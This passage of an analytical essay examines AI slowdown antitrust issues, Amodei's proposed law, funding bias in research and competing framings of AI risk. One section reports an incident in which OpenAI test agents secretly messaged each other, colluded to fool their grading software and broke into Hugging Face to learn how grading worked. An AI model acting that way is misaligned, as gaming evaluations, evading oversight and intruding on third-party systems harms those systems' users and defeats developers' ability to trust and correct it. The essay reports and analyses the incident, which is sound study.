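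The legal risk depends on the design, and Felstead compares several versions of a scheme in which a model that fails a safety test triggers a pause:

| Design | Legal risk | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Probably not, since rivals can carry on |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which triggers the pauses | Intermediate | Better, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
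| The companies agree with one another to pause | High | Best, if they can verify it |
| A statute requires the pause | Largely gone | Yes, if the government enforces it |

If AI companies agree among themselves to pause development, the features that make the pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, are also the best evidence that the agreement is illegal. A company that sincerely wants a slowdown therefore has a good reason to ask Congress to require one, since arranging it privately might be illegal. US courts protect attempts to influence the government, so lobbying for a rule is legal even if the company's only motive is to hurt its rivals. Competition law can stop the companies from forming a private cartel, but voters and legislators have to judge whether a proposed law would give them the same benefits.

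Amodei asked the government to mediate the companies' talks or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide collusion. A waiver for sharing test results would be much less dangerous than one for agreeing on release dates. Officials could also attend the meetings and publish a record of them.

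Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for rules, so their case depends on showing an agreement. The public statements of 12 September are weak evidence of one, because endorsing an essay doesn't commit anyone to delay a product. The only specific promise in Altman's post that day was to admit evaluators. The plaintiffs also allege that the talks began months earlier. Private messages, if any exist, would matter much more than the public statements.

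### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic went public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account. The law would cover only frontier companies. They would have to assess risks whenever they started training a new model or using it internally, and regulators could block training or release if the danger was unacceptable. Companies couldn't use a much more capable model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. States could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm.

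These are strange requests for a company seeking protection. Companies looking for favourable regulation usually want immunity from lawsuits and relief from state laws, and Amodei turned down both. A power to block releases would also hurt Anthropic's largest source of future income, unlike the paperwork SB 53 requires.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of the plan on its own, as Sacks demanded. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. But he calls the measures experiments, so the company can drop them. Its own waiting period is 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, while the law would require 60 to 90. This behavior fits a company that fears falling behind less careful rivals, but it also fits one that wants credit for caution while giving up little.

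Some people think Amodei's plan is too weak to be worth much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI. To these critics, Amodei is offering a mild law when a stricter one is becoming possible, which is often how regulation gets diluted. But Amodei says openly that he considers a ban infeasible and undesirable, and he has argued for proceeding carefully since long before the bill existed.

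Ng's worry about open models is the strongest part of the regulatory capture charge. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic. Amodei has said that he supports testing them as they get closer to the frontier. But anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so a law requiring strong safeguards above some level of capability could effectively ban open models above that level. There may be good safety reasons for such a ban, but it would also protect Anthropic and OpenAI from free models just as those models became serious competitors.

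Whether the law would benefit Anthropic depends a lot on where it sets its thresholds, and Amodei's essay proposes no figures. A threshold just above what Anthropic's best model can do would probably stop Anthropic first. If the threshold were just below that level and models already on sale could stay on the market, Anthropic could keep selling while every company behind it had to pass the new tests.

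## Does the source of funding change what AI research finds?

To set a threshold in the right place, legislators need research on what AI models can do. AI companies carry out or pay for much of that research, and philanthropists who worry about AI pay for a lot of the rest. This money could affect which questions researchers ask, what answers they reach, or how many people read their work. Anyone can count papers and citations, so there is plenty of evidence about questions and readership. It's much harder to tell whether an answer would have been different if someone else had paid.

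Medicine is the best field for studying whether funding affects findings, because thousands of clinical trials address almost the same question, whether a treatment works, and researchers disclose the funding for most of them.

### Drug and device trials

Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, released *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al.) in 2017. It gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

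The table gives the main results. A risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies that have a given feature divided by the share of other studies that have it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
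| Harms results favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Blinding is satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, 63 or 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh and co-authors rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for this difference and low for overall conclusions. The figure for harms is almost uninformative because its interval includes a large difference in either direction.

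By the usual standards, sponsored trials were as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments and keeping track of them, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. But a sponsor can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by choosing the question. A new painkiller will look good against too low a dose of an old one, however carefully the doctors record the results. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other methods the reviewers had in mind, including selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, complained that the standard tools for assessing bias didn't count sponsorship as a risk.

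Sponsored trials might also succeed more often without any bias, if companies abandon unpromising drugs early and pay for trials of the ones likely to work. Nobody assigned sponsors to these trials at random, as economists once did with auditors' pay, so Lundh and co-authors go beyond their data when they write that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results. But better drugs wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies. That finding is the hardest to explain without bias, although it comes from only six papers.

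The link between industry sponsorship and positive results isn't clear in some branches of medicine. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research, of which five found a link and six didn't. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reports no significant link among 67 trials of probiotics and similar additives in infant formula. However, 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials had positive conclusions, against 7 of the 11 that declared other funding, a ratio of about 1.26, which is not far from Cochrane's figures. Eleven trials are too few to distinguish a real difference of this size from chance, so the lack of a significant link is poor evidence that funding doesn't matter.

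Adding other funders may help. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials with both industry and other funding. Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference. These trials are unusually prominent, and successful drugs tend to attract citations, so the percentages would probably be lower for trials in general.

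### How funding can shift a field without changing a result

A company can also change what a field believes by choosing whom to fund. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this industrial selection and uses a group of heart drugs as its main example.

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to treat irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard had suggested that suppressing them could prevent heart attacks, but warned that the drugs might kill people. His Harvard colleagues judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which takes years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured how well the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which takes days or weeks and costs far less.

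Drug companies funded the researchers Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs that the companies' drugs had deadly side effects, they cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views did not change after he took their money, kept publishing and became influential. The companies chose him to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. Measuring heartbeats gradually became the normal way to test them, even for researchers without industry funding. A large randomised trial published in 1989 then showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. They may have killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

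The same thing could happen in AI safety. Suppose that two equally large groups of researchers test models for some dangerous behaviour. One group's method flags a risk in 60% of tests and the other's in 30%, so the average across the field is 45%. A funder who prefers the second method then makes that group eight times as large, so it runs eight tests for every one that the first group runs. The average falls to (60 + 8 × 30) / 9, or about 33%, and the field's results look less worrying even though neither group's findings have changed.

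This doesn't show that the field has become less accurate, because if the first method raises many false alarms, the funder has improved the average. A funder who wanted people to worry could instead double the first group three times, which would raise the average to about 57%. In either case, reporting each method's results separately would undo most of the damage, because readers would still see 60% and 30%.

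#### Holman and Bruner's simulation

Holman and Bruner built a computer model to check that this could happen among perfectly honest scientists. It works as follows:

1. Twenty scientists compare two treatments, which succeed 50% and 45% of the time. Each scientist's method makes each treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is.
2. In each round, each scientist runs 50 to 100 trials of the treatment she thinks is better. She then updates her beliefs from her own results and her colleagues'.
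3. Occasionally a scientist leaves. Her replacement copies the method of a remaining colleague, and is more likely to copy one who runs many trials.
4. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the worse treatment look good enough.

The more the company spent, the less often the scientists settled on the better treatment. When all the scientists used the same method, the company had nobody to select. But even without a company, a wide variety of methods sometimes led the group to the wrong answer.

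Adding a public funder who supported the most productive scientists made things worse, because the scientists the company favoured were already the most productive. In the example with two groups, if a public agency splits its money in proportion to past output, the second group gets eight-ninths of it and the average stays at 33%. If the agency instead pays for another 900 tests for every 900 already run and splits them equally between the groups, the average rises to about 39%.

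In the simulation, the public funder did better by ignoring trials that the company had paid for. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that a real agency could do this, since scientists often fail to disclose their funding properly. They also object that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance how each scientist's method will turn out. In their own version, the company has to learn this from experience and still misleads the field, but giving some grants at random counteracts the effect. Schöppl modelled how scientists exchange arguments in a different way and also concluded that industry could plausibly mislead them, by steering them towards uninformative experiments or by releasing only misleading results.

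These models show that industrial selection is possible, but they don't measure how common it is. The simulated scientists in Holman and Bruner's model also never ask why their methods disagree. Real cardiologists eventually did, and many who had taken industry money helped lead the trial that showed the drugs were harmful. AI researchers could settle some disagreements faster by running both methods on the same AI system and checking which better predicts how it behaves in use.

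### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared how large technology companies fund universities with how tobacco companies did it. They argued that both industries used research funding to look socially responsible, influence events and decisions at universities, shape individual scientists' plans, and find academics who might be useful to them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, summarise the data as showing that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

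*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Evidence that technology companies use tactics similar to those of tobacco companies doesn't show that their funding has a similar effect on research findings.

It is also unclear which results AI companies would want. Tobacco companies had no reason to publicise the dangers of cigarettes, but frontier AI companies publish research on how their models might deceive people or escape control, and critics accuse them of exaggerating. A company could want some dangers to look large and others small. The tobacco comparison is most useful for harms that could lead to lawsuits or drive away customers now.

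### Which risks companies study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what AI companies and universities publish. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They divided credit for joint papers among the institutions involved, and used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and reported that only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias.

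They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses, such as "hospital", "phishing" and "copyright law". About 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. Their counts look less alarming when we separate the topics and allow for the fact that universities publish more:

| Topic | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
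| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. Companies were twice as likely as universities to publish on accuracy, a problem that embarrasses them but that their customers also want fixed. Both companies and universities published almost nothing on copyright. A paper that mentions hospitals may be about building a medical tool rather than about its risks. Strauss and colleagues classified only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety or reliability research.

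Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology (a preoccupation with risks to humanity's survival), but they didn't test either explanation. They sorted papers by where the authors worked, so a Stanford paper that Google paid for counts as a university paper. That could hide some of the effect of company money. Companies might also study a risk and keep the results to themselves, which wouldn't show up in a count of publications.

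The study's funders included the Omidyar Network, which also backs the Humanity AI programme on democracy, labour and education. A foundation with those priorities has reason to support researchers who already think the field neglects everyday harms. Industrial selection could therefore favour Strauss and colleagues' side of the argument too, though this doesn't mean they are wrong.

### Whose papers get cited

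For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% before 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Among papers published from 2018 to 2022, the median number of citations was 86 for those with industry funding, 44 for those with public or nonprofit funding, and 10 for those with no acknowledged funding.

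The medians are more reliable than the paper's headline claim that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% and 2% in the other groups. Those percentages appear to come from dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. The industry-funded group's h-index of 570 means that 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. An industry-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while one with public or nonprofit funding needed 893.

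Gnewuch and Ruas also describe industry-funded research as insular. Industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average, but papers in the other two groups cite their own group at rates even further above average. Industry-funded papers also cite slightly newer work, on average about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cite.

Company-funded papers may get more citations for reasons other than bias, since companies have a lot of computing power, hire well-known researchers and release widely used and cited tools such as Meta's PyTorch. Citations still matter to Holman and Bruner's argument because newcomers tend to copy the methods of influential people. If companies fund researchers whose methods suit the companies, those methods will spread faster when the papers get twice as many citations. Gnewuch and Ruas didn't examine whether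 the methods suited the funders.

### Evidence of biased results

None of these studies of AI papers compares the answers that researchers with different funding got to the same question, which is what the medical reviews do. The closest evidence comes from social media, where Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe several studies that Meta conducted or helped to conduct. (The lead author is the same Joe Bak-Coleman who later criticised AI evaluators.)

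In one study, Meta's researchers accepted a benefit to users' well-being using a lenient threshold, a p-value below 0.1. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no effect. Meta and outside academics used a stricter standard when they studied the 2020 US election. They found that people who left the platform voted for Trump 2.6% less, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes they had tested raised the p-value to 0.076, so they treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

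The correction is good practice, because anyone who tests enough outcomes will find an apparent effect by chance. The academics might well have insisted on it without Meta's involvement. But if a company uses the lenient standard for benefits and the strict one for harms, its research will make its products look better even if every number is correct.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also point out that Meta ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the election study, and that readers didn't learn this when the results first came out. An academic who gets data from a company may have no way to discover such measures. AI evaluators have a similar problem if a company changes a model or its safeguards during a test.

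These examples show how influence can work, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose them for that purpose, so they don't show how often it happens. Social media research also may not be typical of AI research. The claim that industry manipulation is "already well underway" therefore has better support for Meta's social media research than for studies of whether AI models are dangerous.

### Undisclosed affiliations

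Medical researchers could measure the effect of sponsorship because trial reports usually disclose it, but disclosure is less consistent in technology research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog named more than 1,000 people who had received its awards or fellowships, while only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledged funding from the company. The two figures don't give a rate of non-disclosure, since a recipient may have written several papers or none. But the researchers also found academics who declared funding from a company and stated that they had no competing interests.

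In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article didn't mention. The five included Meta's vice-president of AI research and co-founders of Databricks, Together AI, World Labs, Anyscale and :probabl. AI regulation could affect all of these companies.

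A note added to the article in October 2024 stated that several authors had affiliations besides their universities and that the views were personal. The article still didn't name the companies. Specialists would probably have known about some of these jobs, but the article was written for policymakers, who might have read it differently if they had known that some authors could lose money from early regulation.

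The omission doesn't refute the article. Casper and colleagues reported no hidden company ties for the other twelve authors, and plenty of people with nothing to gain think governments should wait for better evidence. Casper and colleagues try to discredit this position by placing quotations from the debates over tobacco and climate change beside a 2024 letter against California's SB 1047 and inviting readers to guess which is which. The exercise cleverly shows that industries can misuse calls for more evidence, but honest scientists make the same calls when the evidence is thin. Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that companies control much of the evidence, so a government that refuses to act without it should at least make companies produce it.

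Hidden ties also make it harder to measure bias. A study that relies on acknowledgements to identify funding will count a paper with undisclosed company money as independent. If company money affects results, the measured difference between company-funded and independent papers will then be smaller than the real one.

### Safety philanthropy

The studies above don't measure how safety philanthropy affects research. Gnewuch and Ruas grouped charities with government agencies, Strauss and colleagues didn't sort papers by funder, and the others are about companies. Even a study that separated charitable from public money would have trouble with programmes that mixed the two, such as the US National Science Foundation's partnership with Open Philanthropy.

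Industrial selection could happen here because the field's biggest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), can choose among researchers with different methods. If it prefers people who already think AI is dangerous, methods that tend to produce evidence of danger will spread, even if no researcher exaggerates. The donors' stakes in Anthropic could have the opposite effect, favoring research that makes Anthropic's approach look adequate.

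A drug company can profit from a false result for as long as doctors keep prescribing the drug, whereas a philanthropist who funds safety research to prevent disasters wastes money by chasing a false alarm. But the philanthropist may never find out that the alarm was false. If no disaster happens, that could be because there was no danger or because the research helped.

Coefficient could test whether its choice of grantees biases the field's findings. It could randomly divide the proposals that reviewers consider good enough to fund into two pools. Its staff would choose grants from one pool as usual and by lottery from the other, and both sets of grantees would test the same AI models. If the researchers chosen by staff reported danger much more often than those chosen by lottery, Coefficient would have a rough measure of its influence. The lottery might also reduce that influence, if Fernández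 Pinto and Fernández Pinto are right about random grants.

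## What does each way of framing AI risk examine, and what does it leave out?

A frame is a way of describing AI risk that settles which dangers researchers look for, whose conduct they examine and what would count as proof. Researchers have already made these choices by the time they pick a method. Funders and companies can benefit from a frame even if every finding that comes out of it is correct. A lottery for AI safety grants would only choose among the proposals the funder receives, and somebody who wants to study whether hiring software discriminates, or whether a few companies control too much computing power, would probably apply elsewhere.

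### Five frames

People who worry about catastrophic risk ask whether advanced AI could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control. Their best-known text is a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023. Signed by leading AI scientists and chief executives, it put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The worry is much older than the AI companies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Many people now take "AI safety" to mean mainly this worry. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that Wikipedia's article on AI safety starts with a broad definition, covering accidents, misuse and other harm, and then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

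The frame of present harms and rights covers problems such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender summed up its message in the title of their 2023 *Scientific American* essay, "AI Causes Real Harm". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded DAIR, a research institute that works in this frame. According to TIME, it studies the poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, on whom the technology industry depends.

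The national security frame examines rivalry between states. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in its 2021 final report that America wasn't ready to defend itself or compete in the age of AI.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry, treats AI mainly as a source of power for a few large companies in *Artificial Power* (2025). Some academics extend this concern about economic power to research. Tech Policy Press's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes an essay's claim that "shaping discourse about the AI industry is itself a form of power".

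People who use the innovation frame see lost progress as the harm to avoid. Marc Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World," for example, calls developing AI a moral obligation.

| Frame | Harm studied | Evidence accepted | Whom it would regulate | Usual funders | What its users seldom ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Extinction, loss of control, mass-casualty attacks | Tests of models, forecasts, theoretical arguments | Frontier AI companies | Coefficient Giving and other safety donors | Who owns the companies, and whom AI harms already |
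| Present harms and rights | Discrimination, fraud, mistreatment of workers | Documented cases, interviews with the people affected | Anyone who sells or uses an AI system | Foundations such as Ford and MacArthur | What much more capable models might do |
| National security | Attack or defeat by a hostile state | Intelligence, security tests, comparisons with China | Chip exporters, companies with weak security | Governments and defence contractors | Whether their own government might misuse AI |
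| Concentration of economic power | Monopoly, political influence | Market shares, ownership records, contracts | The largest technology companies | Foundations such as the Omidyar Network | Whether a small or public developer could cause a disaster |
| Innovation | Slower growth, failed start-ups | Investment, productivity, compliance costs | Regulators, by limiting what they can demand | Investors and technology companies | Who pays when a product fails |

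These are tendencies, and many people combine frames. David Sacks, for example, drew on both innovation and national security to argue against limits on chip exports. *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview with a scholar who studies the safety field, ties the field's sense of urgency to American fear that China will build superhuman AI first. That fear helps companies argue against slowing down, but it doesn't describe everyone in the field. Some think the race itself is the danger, and even Dario Amodei's plan for a slowdown includes agreements with authoritarian governments.

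Every frame also benefits someone financially. A defence contractor gains from fear of China, a struggling start-up from fear of monopoly, and a safety researcher from fear of extinction, so there is no point in looking for a frame with no interests behind it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking exercises. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began working together to fool the software they thought would mark their work. About 700 then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the marking worked.

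This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint report by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They agreed with OpenAI to limit the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid what they were doing, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed.

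People using different frames would have wanted to know different things:

| Frame | A question about the breach | What the joint report covered |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Would these agents have done something much worse, and did their training make them like this? | What they did and how they reasoned, but neither of these questions |
| Present harms and rights | Whose files did the agents reach, and who will compensate those people? | Nothing, since the extent of the break-in was out of scope |
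| National security | Could a hostile government steal such a model or copy the attack? | Nothing, and OpenAI's safeguards were out of scope |
| Concentration of economic power | Why can one company put another's customers at risk and then help decide what investigators examine? | Nothing, though the report describes OpenAI's control over the scope |
| Innovation | Could OpenAI prevent a repeat by fixing its tests, without new laws? | How the test contributed, but not whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work |

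OpenAI asked for the question about the test's design. The answer, that impossible exercises led agents to look for ways to cheat, helps OpenAI because a company can fix a bad exercise more easily than a bad model. The question was still sensible, since preventing another breach requires knowing what caused this one.

OpenAI also chose the dates the analysis covered, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the unauthorised message boards that its agents had been using during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They had insisted on being allowed to describe the scope in general terms, so readers can at least see what was left out.

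The catastrophic risk frame, which METR and Redwood mostly use, doesn't fully explain the gaps, because the investigators didn't get everything they wanted within that frame either. METR had earlier proposed that an investigation like this should also examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Someone who fears a catastrophe would probably care most about those questions. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot". Greenblatt's summary of the findings is partly reassuring, though, because the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the marking software.

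More time would have filled some of the gaps. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But the fuller investigation METR proposes, as The Decoder describes it, would still mostly examine why a model misbehaved and whether the developer's remedies would work. It wouldn't necessarily have told a Hugging Face customer whether the agents had read their private files. Hugging Face was in a better position to find that out, so the omission isn't a failing of the investigators. It is a problem only if officials or journalists treat a report on the agents' behaviour as a full account of the breach.

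The choice of subject can also affect whom readers blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that organisations may overstate the independence of AI systems and obscure the human decisions around them. The joint report gives the names that agents chose for themselves and quotes one agent's excited reaction to finding the others. These details are evidence of how the agents reasoned, but they are so vivid that a reader could remember the agents and forget that people at OpenAI had decided to launch tens of thousands of them at once.

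### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the catastrophic risk frame say that it draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. They also say it flatters the companies by implying that their products are powerful enough to end the world. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers that editorial. AI Now also treats talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost anything a person can) as a story that serves the companies.

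In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) make the broadest version of the charge. TESCREAL is their acronym for a group of beliefs, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they think motivate the race to build artificial general intelligence. They trace these beliefs to the Anglo-American eugenics movement and argue that the race produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

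In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. The history behind the label, even if right, can't show whether a very capable AI system would be dangerous, and Wiener's worry didn't depend on anyone's plans for utopia. Evidence on accountability has to come from what companies do. Gebru and Torres's practical advice is closer to that of some safety campaigners than their tone suggests. They want researchers to work on well-defined tasks that allow for safety protocols, and to stop trying to build a system that knows everything. People who want to ban superintelligent AI because they fear extinction could agree to that.

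*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the distraction argument step by step. One version of the argument holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from current harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the hype, which is that ChatGPT attracted the interest and the money, and concern about extinction followed. It adds that companies do talk about immediate harms when these threaten their brands. It also cites OpenAI agreements that restricted discussion of all kinds of harm, which would be hard to explain if the company wanted people to talk about extinction.

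This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear as a diversion, but a weaker one to the claim that the fear is useful to them, since a company can benefit from a fear it didn't create. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract people from current harms.

#### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a uniform style so that only the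 content would differ. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years, and how big the impact would be.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. A dash means that the researchers reported no result for that study.

| Study | Participants | AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) |
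|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.28 | +0.18 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 3,000 in the US and UK | – | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.25 | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, the figures in the last three columns should be negative. Only one is, the fall of 0.42 in May. That fall would easily have been statistically significant on its own, but correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised its p-value to 0.051, just above the usual threshold. A sceptic could fairly object that the result missed the threshold only because of the correction. The larger June study is better evidence against distraction, because the rating rose slightly there. A calculation from its p-value suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

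People were also more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read. They rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them, but expected both to have about the same impact if they happened.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effect of reading such headlines for years, and very weak evidence about policymakers. A voter can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a Senate committee has to divide its time between extinction and issues like hiring software, and agencies have fixed budgets and a limited number of staff who understand AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance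 agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Existing laws don't settle whether concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks, while the EU's AI Act and various state laws on automated hiring address more ordinary harms. Researchers could count hearings, staff and enforcement actions on present harms before and after extinction became a political subject in 2023, and compare legislatures that took it up with similar ones that didn't. If work on present harms declined only in the legislatures that took up extinction, that would support the critics.

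Campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't mobilised people for long, whereas public concern rises with talk of jobs, relationships and mental health. A group mainly worried about extinction might therefore campaign about jobs. That would draw attention to a present harm, but supporters might not know the group's main goal. This is a milder form of the problem with election ads that AI donors pay for but that never mention AI.

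### Taking the companies for granted

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with everyday abuse. The two trends may not be connected, since many technology companies were laying people off at the time, but they suggest that a company can take safety seriously in one frame and neglect it in another.

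The question in their title leads to a deeper complaint, that technical safety research takes for granted that the companies exist and who owns them. A researcher who tests whether a model deceives its developer assumes the developer should be in control. If the model passes, the researcher calls it safer, regardless of who the developer is or what the developer plans to do. Similarly, someone could answer all seven questions about the Hugging Face breach perfectly without asking whether a private company should be free to run such an experiment.

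This assumption is convenient for the companies because it turns a political question about who should control AI into a technical one that their own staff are good at answering. It also limits what evaluators can offer. METR can tell Anthropic that its monitoring has gaps, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to let METR work inside the company to study whether Anthropic should be broken up.

However, the complaint no longer describes everyone who worries about catastrophe. Encode joined a dispute over ownership when it supported the legal case against OpenAI's restructuring, and PauseAI wants development to stop whoever the owner is. Changing the owner also wouldn't remove the technical questions, since even a publicly owned laboratory would need to know whether its agents might break out of a test.

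### The safety field's shared habits

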